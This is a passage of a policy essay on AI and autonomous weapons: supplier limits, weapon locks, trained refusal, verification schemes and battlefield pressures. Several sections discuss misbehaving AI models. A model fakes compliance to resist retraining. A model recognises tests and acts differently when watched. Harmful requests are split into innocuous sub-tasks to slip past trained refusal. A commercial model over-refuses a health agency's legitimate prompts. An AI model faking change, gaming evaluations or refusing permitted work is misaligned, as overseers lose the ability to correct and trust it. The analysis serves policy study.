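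### A limit with an expiry date

Anthropic gives different reasons for its two limits. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), it opposes domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, but it says AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Amodei told the Pentagon in January that the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail.

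Like other limits based on unreliability, this one is closer to a moratorium than to a categorical line. But while it lasts, it works like a ban, because the Pentagon can't get around it by showing that Claude did well in a particular test.

Reliability may not be the company's only reason. Anthropic also told the court that giving up its limits would contradict its "deeply held values", and in a January essay Amodei called for "bright red lines" to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". That fear doesn't depend on how reliable the models are. If Anthropic wants the limit to remain in force as models improve, it should say so in the contract. If it doesn't, it should specify in the contract what error rate would end the limit, under what conditions, and who would measure it. Otherwise the supplier and the buyer will each decide for themselves when the limit has expired.

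### Other developers' terms

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The contract wording that OpenAI published lets the Pentagon use the system for all lawful purposes, but bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This forbids much less than Anthropic's clause. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and if the Pentagon loosens its policy, OpenAI's limit loosens too. In an internal memo that the press later obtained, Amodei called the safeguards in the deal "safety theater".

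Developers have also changed their general terms without any change in the law. OpenAI's usage policies prohibited "military and warfare" uses until January 2024. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons, but removed the promise from its principles in February 2025. Some staff at both companies seem to disagree with their employers' present positions. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic that employees of OpenAI and Google signed in a personal capacity.

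Anthropic estimated that the government's measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026. The appeals court was sceptical that the company's reputation had suffered, because its valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. A company of that size can afford to keep its limit, but a small supplier that depends on military contracts probably can't. Either way, the limit covers only one company's model, so it won't keep autonomous weapons out of use if a rival offers an adequate model on looser terms. An army could also download a publicly released model, which no supplier could refuse to provide.

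### Checks inside the weapon

Arkin's "ethical governor" is named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the software that controls a robot and the robot's weapon. When the software proposes an attack, such as firing at a truck, the governor checks the proposal against a stored list of constraints drawn from the law of war and the rules of engagement. Some are prohibitions, such as not firing near a hospital, and others are obligations, such as destroying enemy vehicles in a certain area. The governor permits an attack only if it violates no prohibition and at least one obligation calls for it. The robot then fires only if the governor can find a combination of weapon, aim point and firing position that keeps the expected civilian harm within bounds.

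The robot holds its fire by default, which is a strength of the design. But the governor can apply its constraints only to the output of the sensors and recognition software. If they classify an ambulance as a military truck, a governor working as designed will apply the rule for military trucks. The governor also needs a number for how much civilian harm a target is worth, which someone has to choose in advance.

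Even a perfect governor of this kind would enforce existing law but not the ban on machines deciding to kill, because it would let the robot choose its own lawful targets. Engineers could add a constraint, based on the strict clause, requiring that a person has picked out the target and the robot has tracked it since. This would be easier to program than the law of war, because the robot would not have to recognise a surrender or weigh lives against military advantage.

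Hardware can enforce the same constraint more firmly. A separate chip could keep the weapon's firing circuit disconnected until the chip receives a coded authorisation from a device that an officer holds. The code would specify the target and an expiry time, and the targeting computer would be unable to produce it. American nuclear weapons have had coded locks since the 1960s, but those control only whether anyone can use the weapon, not which target it hits.

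The expiry time largely determines what such a lock enforces. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 1.7 kilometres in a minute, so if a code lasts a minute, a jammed drone could finish its attack before the lock disarmed it. If the code lasts ten hours and specifies only a class of targets, the drone can search for and attack targets all day. The lock also checks only for a valid key, so it can't detect whether the officer looked at the target or whether her headquarters has connected the device to a script that approves everything. Because the government that owns the weapon also controls the keys, the lock protects against faulty software and theft better than against misuse by that government.

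Limits of time and place are simpler still. The weapon compares its clock and position with stored values and disarms itself when it passes either limit. A timer is hard for an enemy to interfere with, but false navigation signals can make a drone calculate that it is still inside its area after it has left. Neither check identifies who is there, so a drone that stays inside its boundary can still attack a school bus.

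### Models trained to refuse

A general-purpose model such as Claude answers requests and, if an operator gives it access to other software, can also carry out long tasks by itself. It has no firing circuit. Developers train such models to decline certain requests, and may add filters that monitor their use. On the commercial version of Claude, the filters can intervene when they detect harmful activity. On Claude Gov they can only record a risk score, which Anthropic can't see, so enforcing the rule there depends on the model's training and the contract.

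Trained refusal works best when the purpose is clear from the request. A model can recognise an instruction to find the men in a video and direct a drone at each of them. It can't reliably recognise that its output will contribute to a killing when the request covers only part of the work, such as ranking a list of phones by how often they move together or planning the shortest route between 12 points. The same tasks occur in epidemiology and parcel delivery. If targeting software divides an attack into 50 such requests, the model may complete all of them without any mention of a weapon.

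Models also refuse legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, used a commercial version of Claude that rejected some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve the problem. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court still counted past refusals as evidence of the risk.

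The table shows how each safeguard would deal with five problems if the governor enforces only the law of war, the lock requires a code for each target, and a general-purpose model helps run the operation.

| Problem | Ethical governor | Authorisation lock | Limits of time and place | Trained refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sensors mistake an ambulance for a military truck | Permits the attack | Stops it only if the officer notices | Permit it inside the area | Unlikely to help if the model gets the same wrong label |
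| The drone chooses a lawful target that no human picked | Permits it | Stops it | Permit it inside the area | May stop it, if the model knows that no human chose |
| A script approves every target | Permits the lawful ones | Accepts the codes | Have no effect | May stop it, if someone asks the model to write the script |
| The drone flies out of its area | Stops it only if the area is one of its constraints | Depends on the code | Stop it, unless the enemy fakes the navigation signal | No effect if the model isn't steering |
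| A planner has phones ranked without saying why | Not involved | Not involved | Not involved | The model probably complies |

### Refusing orders and accepting control

Soldiers must refuse orders that are clearly unlawful, and some people would like machines to do the same. Others mainly want machines to always stay under human control. These aims conflict when the human in control gives an unlawful order.

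Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Under the draft, models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. When Microsoft published the draft in September, it had not yet used it in training. It plans a revised version to guide development from 2027.

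Control can mean the power to stop a machine or the power to make it act. A model that always lets people stop it can still refuse to help with a massacre, and both the machine-decision ban and the human-decision rule allow such refusals. But a refusal can also lead to deaths. If a ship's gun refuses to fire at a missile because it can't rule out that the object is an airliner, the crew may die.

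Retraining is a harder problem. Suppose a commander tells engineers to remove the model's refusal. If the model resists, perhaps by pretending to have changed, nobody controls it, and it may be wrong about what the law forbids. If it accepts the change, its refusal lasts only as long as the commander wants.

The best arrangement is probably a model that may decline to start an attack but never resists people who stop, correct or replace it. Arkin's design makes a similar compromise by letting operators override the governor and holding them responsible when they do. The model should also refuse early, while the staff are still planning and can reconsider or use another tool. If it stops working when aircraft are already in the air, it causes the kind of failure that worried Katsas. This arrangement gives up some of the protection that soldiers' refusals offer against a ruler, because engineers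 who retrain one model can change every copy of it.

A buyer or an inspector would want to test whether a model's refusals are real, but models increasingly recognise tests. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This doesn't prove that the suspicion changed the model's behaviour. But a model that refuses to select human targets when it suspects a test might comply in the field. The Pentagon would worry about the reverse, because a model could pass its acceptance tests and then refuse during an operation.

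Testers could look only at the cases in which the model expressed no suspicion, but at that rate 1,000 scenarios would yield about 40. If the model refused in all 40, it might still comply with up to about 7% of such requests. It might also have had suspicions it didn't express.

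## Checking that the rule is obeyed

Checks made before a weapon enters service are unreliable because a model may recognise that it is being tested and because software is easy to change. A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can have the same airframe, camera, computer and warhead. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, warn that converting a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one could be as simple as throwing a software switch. Even if a government let inspectors read its code, which few armed forces would accept, its engineers could upload a different version after the inspectors left.

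Arms inspectors usually have something physical to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Russian missiles that looked the same from outside, although a treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by the neutrons their warheads emitted. Laboratories can also identify the residue of a chemical attack. But inspectors can't tell from a drone's wreckage whether an officer approved the strike.

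### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter from the Turkish company STM that dives at its target and explodes. An operator can fly it, or it can steer itself by machine vision. In March 2020 Libya's internationally recognised government, with Turkish support, began an offensive against the forces of Khalifa Haftar. A year later, a panel of experts on Libya reported to the UN Security Council (2021) that uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's convoys and retreating troops. The panel added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

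The panel's wording supports less than the claim in several news outlets that robots might have killed people on their own for the first time. Because of the word "or", piloted aircraft may have carried out any particular attack, and a weapon that doesn't require a link may still have had one. The sentence about programming has no footnote, and the passage gives no date, place or victim for any attack by a Kargu-2. The panel's phrase "significant casualties" refers to the air-defence systems of Haftar's forces, though an article in The Verge, reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, applied it to the forces themselves. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) also notes that the panel does not say for certain that such systems killed anyone without human supervision. The panel did establish that Turkey had broken the UN arms embargo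 by sending the Kargu-2 to Libya.

Turkey and the manufacturer, STM, denied that the drones had attacked autonomously. According to EurAsian Times, STM's chief executive said an operator presses a button and can cancel the attack at any time before the strike. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, the Turkish defence official İsmail Demir conceded that autonomous attack was technically possible but insisted that a human gives the final order. In May 2026, STM (2026) advertised the "fully autonomous destruction of targets" by 20 Kargu drones under one operator at a military exercise. The advertisement is good evidence of what the drone can do now, but not of how soldiers used it six years earlier.

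To settle the question, investigators would have had to link one drone to one attack, with a date, a place and a victim. This would have been difficult because, as the war studies lecturer Jack McDonald pointed out, missiles and howitzers were hitting the same forces. Investigators would also have needed the drone's settings for that flight, since its software could show only that it was able to attack alone. A recording of the radio traffic would have helped, but silence on the control channel would have proved little if a pilot had marked the target before the link ended. To find out whether one had, they would have needed the control station's log or credible testimony from the operator.

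Even then, people might have disagreed about what to call the weapon. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, says that if the drones only locked on to targets and tracked them, they were closer to heat-seeking missiles.

### A drone without an antenna

Investigators had much better evidence after 6 July 2026, when Russian Molniya drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that the drones carried cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for contacting an operator. The drone that killed the civilians flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Its computer's memory was unencrypted, so Ukrainian experts could read which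 kinds of object it was trained to attack. They believe that an operator programmed it to fly to the petrol station and that the software then chose what to hit there, such as a propane tank. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone struck the wall of an apartment building on the way and exploded near people sheltering below.

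This evidence comes from one side in the war. The New York Times article does not include the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, though reporters photographed the computers in two other drones. Still, the missing antennas are strong evidence that nobody approved the final target in flight.

Most cases will be less clear. *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia’s New AI‑Powered Shahed‑136 Drone* (Litnarovych, 2025) describes a drone with both a radio modem, for manual control from up to 150 kilometres away, and an artificial vision module. If such a drone killed someone, its wreckage probably wouldn't show whether a person or the software had chosen the target. An army that wanted to hide its autonomous attacks could also encrypt the drone's computer and add a radio that it never used.

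### National weapons reviews

A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine, before they use a new weapon, whether it would be unlawful. This national review can detect a forbidden mode early, because the reviewers can see code and test results that no foreign inspector would get. It exposes no secrets to other countries, since the government can keep the findings to itself. But the government is then judging its own weapon, and nobody else can check the verdict. A review can also miss a later software update or a use the reviewers didn't consider.

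### Sealed records of each authorisation

Since inspecting software won't settle the matter, Gubrud and Altmann, two physicists who campaign for a ban, propose checking individual attacks afterwards.

Suppose an officer orders a drone to fire at a truck. Her console saves what was on her screen, the commands she gave, a video of her hands on the controls, and codes that identify her and her commander. The army keeps this record. A device on the console then computes a hash of the record, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the record and can't be used to reconstruct it. The device, which Gubrud and Altmann call a "glass box" because its design is public, stores the hash with the time of the order.

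The console also sends the hash and the time to a second glass box on the drone, which separately logs the moment of firing. If the drone's box contains the console's hash, the console and the drone were in contact. The order must also have an earlier time stamp than the shot, or it can't have caused the shot. An international organisation collects the hashes at regular inspections. Later it can ask for the full record of an attack, recompute the hash, and check whether it matches the one collected.

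In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) expects the organisation to wait months, though probably not much longer than a year, so that the record no longer helps the enemy. That is a long time for a rival to keep complying without knowing whether the other side does. Altmann also adapts the scheme to drones that destroy themselves, which would send their data to the control station just before the attack. The station would store both hashes.

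The scheme can detect both an attack that no person ordered and any later change to the record. Gubrud and Altmann say that someone who stole the stored codes would find only gibberish. But the time stamps would be readable and would show how often an army attacks and at what hours. When the organisation asks for a full record, it also learns how well the sensors work and how the operators work.

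A matching hash proves only that nobody has changed the record since the box sealed it. An army could still film an officer pressing a button for a target that software had already picked, or leave some drones unregistered and without a box. A drone whose link is jammed may also be unable to send its last data. Even honest armies would then have gaps in their records, so a dishonest one could blame its own gaps on jamming.

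The scheme also registers weapons, but the software that picks the targets may run on a server. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a register of AI systems, each tied to an identified legal person. Such a register could help if states were willing to list their targeting software, but they would probably consider it more secret than their drones.

### Inspections, visible hardware and insiders

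Some attacks look suspicious even to someone who hasn't seen the records. Altmann gives the examples of reactions that seem too fast for a human, and a swarm that splits into more independent groups than the available operators could control. Inspectors could then examine the wreckage, ask for the sealed record and question the crew. This might expose an unregistered weapon, which a check of the records alone would miss. But the inspectors would also see a unit's equipment and perhaps learn its positions. The inspection fails if the explosion has destroyed the computer, or if whoever holds the ground has removed the wreckage. An army could also slow its drones down so that their reactions looked human.

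In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann add routine inspections of the places where armies develop, test and store such weapons. They expect that states would struggle to hide the extensive testing that powerful autonomous weapons need. This is plausible for a swarm that has to be tested over open country, but less so for an update to drones that an army already flies every day.

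Limits on visible hardware can be checked without reading software. The easiest rule to check would be a ban on all armed vehicles without a crew on board, since inspectors can see bomb bays, weapon mounts and the absence of a cockpit. Altmann would prefer this, but he notes that around 40 countries already own armed drones and won't give them up soon. A narrower rule could require every armed drone to carry a working communications link. Checking for the link would expose little more than the drone's appearance. This rule would have caught the drones in Zaporizhzhia, but it would miss a drone whose crew left the link off.

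A limit on onboard computers would be harder to justify because it would also remove weapons that both the ban and the human-decision rule allow, such as a drone that needs a computer to follow a target its pilot has marked. The limit would also be hard to enforce, because the Nvidia modules start at $249 and US export controls don't cover them.

Insiders can reveal things that leave no physical evidence. An engineer who wrote a script to approve every target knows the approvals are false, even if all the hashes match. Gubrud and Altmann want national laws that require soldiers and citizens to report violations and refuse to take part in them. Whistleblowers may also disclose lawful secrets, so a treaty would need a confidential way for them to reach the inspectors. Even then, a breach can stay hidden if the few people who know about it fear prison.

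An insider's claim can also be impossible to confirm. Small Wars Journal (2026) recounts a Ukrainian drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, claiming that drones in a test were allowed to select and kill targets without human oversight. Ukraine has not confirmed the claim and officially fields no such systems. Yet Tom's Hardware reports that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. With sealed records, a tip that named a unit and a date would be much more useful, because inspectors could ask for that unit's records for that day.

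### How many records to check

Without a tip, inspectors can draw records at random. If a share *p* of all attacks breaks the rule, the chance that *n* randomly drawn records include no breach is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one breach, inspectors need to draw enough records to bring this figure down to 5% or less. If 1% of attacks break the rule, they need at least 299 records.

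| Share of attacks in breach | Records needed | Records needed if inspectors recognise only half the breaches they see |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

When there have been many attacks, the total hardly affects how many records need checking. A small total allows a somewhat smaller sample. For example, if a state has carried out only 1,000 attacks and 10 were in breach, checking 258 records is enough.

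A clean sample does not prove that there were no breaches. If 500 of 100,000 attacks were in breach, inspectors who drew 299 records would find no breaches about 22% of the time. A categorical ban permits no breaches at all, but sampling can only show that they are probably rare.

The calculation also assumes that every attack has the same chance of being in the sample. Suppose a state has carried out 10,000 attacks, of which 100 were in breach. If the state chooses which 299 records to hand over, it will take them from the 9,900 clean ones, and the chance of finding a breach is zero. Asking for 3,000 records wouldn't help, because the state has enough clean ones. The chance is also zero if the inspectors draw the sample themselves but the state has left the 100 breaches off the list they draw from.

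Missing records can also make the sample unreliable. If 1% of attacks breach the rule, a sample of 299 contains about three breaches on average, so a state allowed to excuse a few records as lost to jamming could hide every breach. The treaty should count a missing record as a breach unless the state can show that jamming destroyed it.

Inspectors also need a way to find attacks missing from the state's list. They could start from wreckage, craters and videos of strikes, and ask the state for its record of each attack. If any attack has no record, the list is incomplete and a random sample from it can't be trusted.

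### Which rule is easier to verify

A ban on possessing weapons that could choose their own targets is nearly impossible to verify, for the same reason that inspecting software fails. A ban on using them is more practical, because a state can produce evidence that a person picked the target. Altmann therefore wants to implement the prohibition by requiring that an accountable human control each attack.

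Sealed records could therefore be used to check compliance with both the machine-decision ban and the human-decision rule, but inspectors would look for different things in them. Under the strict version of the ban, they would check that someone marked the person or crewed vehicle and that the weapon tracked that target continuously afterwards, both of which should be in the data. Under the human-decision rule, they would also have to judge the officer's part in the decision. The record would reveal if an officer approved 300 targets with one click, but like any log it couldn't show whether a more careful officer understood what she saw or felt free to refuse. Planted errors can't show this either, because they test a unit's reviewers in general, not the decision in a particular attack.

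The ban is therefore easier to verify, if it covers use and not possession. A human-decision rule that required only a command for each attack would be about as easy to check, but the 300 approvals would satisfy it.

Good evidence about a machine may not settle whether an attack broke the rule. In Zaporizhzhia, the software apparently aimed at an object with nobody on board, so the strict ban would not cover the attack, although three people died. Under the human-decision rule, investigators would have to find out what the person who chose the petrol station knew about who would be there, which they can't learn from the wreckage.

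## Keeping the rule under battlefield pressure and rivalry

The drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia carried no antenna, so Ukrainian jammers had no link to break. An army can remove the human from an attack for a practical reason like this without deciding that machines should choose whom to kill. Armies face pressure to remove the human when links break, when attacks arrive faster than people can react, and when they have more drones than operators. Rivalry adds to this pressure because each army fears that the other has already done so.

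### Broken links

Most drones need a continuous link to an operator, and CSIS calls this link their critical weakness. Jamming can break it, and so can a drone's own maneuvers. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now studies combat lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, gives the example of the Hornet, a strike drone controlled through an onboard Starlink terminal. The terminal can lose the satellite when the drone dives steeply, according to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль*, which relays his interview with Business Insider.

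Suppose a brigade loses many drones this way and asks its software supplier for help. An update lets the drone keep following a truck that the pilot has marked. But trucks drive behind trees, so the next update lets the drone look for the truck within 50 metres of where it disappeared. Some trucks have gone further by then, so the supplier widens the search to a kilometre. Several trucks may now match the stored image, and the drone attacks the first one it finds. Every update fixed a fault that pilots had complained about, and nobody proposed letting the drone choose its own target.

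The strict version of the ban requires a weapon to track its marked target continuously, so it would already forbid the 50-metre search. The brigade would probably find this unreasonable, since the drone is still looking for the truck the pilot marked.

*Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons, gives a further reason for Russian forces to let drones search for targets (Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, 2026). A pilot needs a satellite network like Starlink or a complicated chain of relays to hit moving vehicles far behind the front. Without either, an army can attack only targets whose coordinates it already knows. A drone that searches an area by itself removes that limit. The study adds that existing hardware and software can do this, so an army only has to stop asking the operator to confirm the target.

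Jamming alone doesn't force this choice. Since 2024 some drones have trailed a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot, who keeps control until impact. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a field study for the French institute Ifri, credits these drones with making much electronic warfare obsolete. But the cable limits their range and can snag, so they can't replace a Hornet, which flies up to 200 kilometres.

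### Speed

Missiles can arrive too quickly for a person to approve each shot, so navies let guns fire at them automatically, and few people object.

The same argument can lead an army to automate more. Suppose a base lets its guns fire automatically at incoming drones. The enemy then launches drones from a helicopter just out of range, so the commander lets the system fire missiles at the helicopter too. Later the drones come from a team on the ground that can launch again within a minute, so the commander lets the system attack any launch site it detects. Each order protects soldiers from an attack that has already begun, but the last one lets a machine choose people to kill.

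There is less evidence that speed removes humans from ordinary attacks. Kasapoğlu, of the Hudson Institute, describes the war in Ukraine as a battle fought at machine speed, and American targeting doctrine also cites the speed of future war. But a small attack drone usually flies for minutes before it strikes, which gives its pilot time to choose a target. Speed is a good reason to automate defence against missiles and drones, but a much weaker one for letting a drone find and attack trucks on its own.

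That could change if attackers automate first. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) argues that swarms attacking without human approval would force the other side to automate its defences. It compares the danger to a "flash crash", a sudden fall in share prices that trading programs cause by reacting to one another. Two automated forces could escalate a clash before anyone understood how it had started.

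### More drones than operators

A strike with one small drone typically takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer and a commander, according to CSIS. Ukraine has far more drones than such teams. NV's *БПЛА наносят оккупантам 95% потерь на фронте* reports that in July a Pentagon official, Travis Metz, expected Ukraine to make 6 to 7 million small attack drones in 2026. Pilots are also prime targets.

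The obvious remedy is to give each operator more drones. If 20 drones reach their targets within the same minute, one operator has three seconds for each. She can't examine a target in three seconds, so her commander lets her approve all 20 as a group. When that is still too slow, she approves an area, and the drones choose targets within it.

The shortage is real, but using many drones doesn't in itself require machines to select targets. If Ukraine launched all 500,000 drones in a month, 2,000 teams could fly them at about eight per team per day. At six people per team, that is 12,000 people, which is a lot but not impossible for an army of several hundred thousand. A simultaneous attack by many drones is harder, because the teams can't spread the work over a day.

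Small Wars Journal points out that armies write rules for a weapon when they buy it, but a software update can give it new abilities a week later. Units may come to treat removing the human from the decision to kill as a practical necessity, without waiting for formal approval. An army could therefore cross the line through many local decisions that never reach the officials responsible for upholding it.

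### What has happened since 2025

Both sides in Ukraine routinely use machine vision to guide weapons onto targets that a person has chosen. Meduza reports that, until the recent tests, this was the only large-scale use of machine vision in attacks. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, cites 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026 by intermediate-range drones, a class that includes the Hornet. Analysts assessed these strikes, so the figure doesn't depend on a manufacturer's claims. It shows that the drones are effective, but not whether a person or a machine picked each vehicle.

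CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study based on dozens of interviews, found no true autonomy on the battlefield. In 2024 Ukraine started buying 10,000 drones with AI, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Kostiuk and colleagues found in February 2026 that humans still controlled lethal decisions and people and machines worked together in small groups rather than in autonomous swarms.

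*Drone Swarms Go to War*, a technology newsletter's account, instead calls swarms a "battlefield staple". It describes small groups of Ukrainian drones that use software from the American startup Swarmer to work out among themselves which drone attacks first and when. The two accounts differ on how common swarms are, but not necessarily on who chooses the targets, because drones can work out the order of attack after a person has picked the targets.

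The best evidence of a machine selecting targets comes from Russia's attacks on Zaporizhzhia. Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous drones there since May 2026. Local air-defence officials told the New York Times that the drones aim at pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations, and at military recruitment centres. Kramer's *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* quotes the CSIS researcher Kateryna Bondar, who considers that July strike the first documented case of an autonomous Russian drone killing civilians.

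Russia had been using another drone, the V2U, in combat since February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Ukrainian military intelligence took one apart and found the same type of Nvidia computer. The V2U could therefore run software that selects targets, but the computer doesn't show whether it did so in any particular attack.

CSIS's paper on defining autonomy, which Bondar co-wrote, says that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end" autonomy in a drone, but later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. "End-to-end" autonomy seems to mean that a drone receives only a goal and works out its own route, target and method of attack. The drones in Zaporizhzhia did much less, since their operators apparently directed them to a petrol station and let them choose what to hit there. A drone well short of full autonomy can therefore still select its own target.

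Ukraine has run similar tests. Mykhailo Fedorov, its defence minister for the first half of 2026, told the New York Times that an autonomous Ukrainian system had attacked fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Meduza knew of no reported deaths from these attacks. Fedorov wants more autonomous weapons and may exaggerate their progress, but a former minister's admission is better evidence than a company's advertisement.

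The evidence that Ukrainian drones have hunted people is weaker. It rests mainly on Kokhanovskyy's unconfirmed account, in which ten drones cut their links near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024 and searched for Russian soldiers. The autonomous killings that Tom's Hardware dates to 2024 may have happened in the same test, so the two reports don't clearly confirm each other. In March 2026 soldiers from Ukraine's Khartiia brigade described a drone that can work with or without a pilot, made by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat. According to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), its software uses a database to distinguish a specific target, locks on and guides the drone to it. This could mean that the drone selects targets, or only that it recognises what its pilot is pointing at.

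In the Middle East, the public evidence is mostly about software that nominates targets, such as Lavender in Gaza. Small Wars Journal contrasts the test that Kokhanovskyy describes with the AI-assisted targeting in the war with Iran, in which humans kept the final decision under American practice. There is even less evidence for Sudan. Jaura (2026), in *The Race to Keep War Under Human Control*, lists Sudan and Gaza among the wars that are speeding the shift to autonomy, but describes no attack in either place in which a machine selected the target. Frequent drone strikes are not evidence of autonomy, because a pilot may have steered every drone.

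| What the drone does | Who selects the target | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a target after losing its link | The pilot | Strong, from both sides in Ukraine |
| Agrees with other drones on the order of attack | A person, if operators chose the targets | Mixed, since Kostiuk and colleagues found little swarming |
| Flies to a place and picks an object there | The software | Strong for Russia, from wreckage and code, and an ex-minister's word for Ukraine |
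| Searches for soldiers and attacks them | The software | A developer's claim, which Ukraine has not confirmed |

### What the hit rates measure

Guidance software makes drones far more effective. According to CSIS's 2025 study, 10 to 20% of strikes reach their target without autonomous navigation, compared with 70 to 80% with it. For a brigade with 1,000 drones, that would mean about 750 hits instead of 150. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College's journal, gives a smaller improvement, from 30–50% to around 80%. The starting points may differ because pilots and jamming conditions vary. CSIS based its study on interviews with officers and manufacturers, not a controlled trial, and manufacturers have an interest in reporting a low starting point.

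Either way, these figures concern finishing an attack without a pilot's constant control. Both the machine-decision ban and the human-decision rule allow this if a person chose the target. An army could therefore keep the improvement from 15% to 75% under the ban, so that improvement is not a reason to reject it. What an army would lose is any further gain from letting the drone choose the target, which neither figure includes.

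Hit rates also don't show whether the drone hit the right thing. The Molfar and AIN study argues that an attacker with enough drones could ignore even a 25% error rate. The figure is hypothetical, but the reasoning is plausible. If 250 of 1,000 cheap drones go wrong, the attacker can send 250 more. In a city, though, each drone that goes wrong may hit somebody. Defenders can also raise the error rate. In Zaporizhzhia they have propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the drones' image recognition, and a drone that fails to find its tank may attack something else.

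### Restraint as a repeated game

Fedorov worries most that Russia will deploy autonomous robots first. He told the Washington Post, in an interview carried in Spanish in Prensa Libre's *Exministro de Defensa de Ucrania afirma que los robots con IA*, that once someone deploys the first ones, their spread will be practically inevitable and irreversible. He wants Ukraine to gain the advantage and write the rules afterwards. Countries at peace make similar arguments. When Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, he said war was changing faster than "the process to support it", according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

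A simple model shows when two rivals could keep a ban. In each period, each state either obeys the ban or secretly uses the forbidden weapons. If both obey, each gets a benefit of 3 per period. A state that cheats while the other obeys gets 5 per period until the other detects it. After that, both use the weapons in every later period and each gets 1 per period.

Let *k* be the number of periods before detection, and let *d*, between 0 and 1, be the weight a state gives to the next period compared with this one. A payoff two periods away then has weight *d*², and so on.

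Cheating brings 2 more than obeying in every period before detection and 2 less in every period after it. Since the gain and the loss are equal, a state should obey if the share of the total weight that lies after detection, *d*^*k*, is at least half.

In symbols, obeying forever is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − *d*). Cheating is worth 5 for the first *k* periods and 1 afterwards, or [5(1 − *d*^*k*) + *d*^*k*]/(1 − *d*). Obeying is at least as good if

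3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*^*k*, which means *d*^*k* ≥ 0.5.

If undetected cheating were worth 9 instead of 5, the gain would be 6 and the loss still 2, so the threshold would rise from 2/4 (0.5) to 6/8 (0.75).

| Periods before detection | Lowest *d* if cheating pays 5 | Lowest *d* if cheating pays 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

War makes restraint harder because it lowers *d*. If each period is a month, a secure government might have a *d* of 0.99, and restraint then holds even if detection takes 68 months. A government at war that sees a 10% chance of defeat each month, and cares about nothing after defeat, has a *d* of at most 0.9, so detection has to come within six months for restraint to hold. Altmann's scheme for checking sealed records might take about a year, which would be quick enough to deter the secure government but not the one at war.

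Cheating may also go undetected. If the chance of detection is *q*, a state has reason to obey only if *q* × *d*^*k* is at least 0.5. A state that thinks it will probably get away with cheating, so that *q* is below 0.5, has no reason in this model to obey, however much it cares about the future.

The model omits false alarms. Fibre-optic drones and drones that have lost their link give off no radio signal, so an enemy could mistake either for an autonomous weapon. In the model, a single mistake of this kind would end restraint permanently, whereas real states can investigate, complain or retaliate temporarily. The model also includes only two states. In a treaty with 100 members, using the forbidden weapons to punish one cheat might break the obligation to the other 98.

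It also leaves out sanctions, the loss of allies and soldiers' own objections, all of which make cheating less attractive. It shows that restraint can last, but not that it will begin. If obeying while the other side cheats yields less than 1, a state that expects the other side to cheat should cheat too, whatever its *d*.

### Whether both sides would lose

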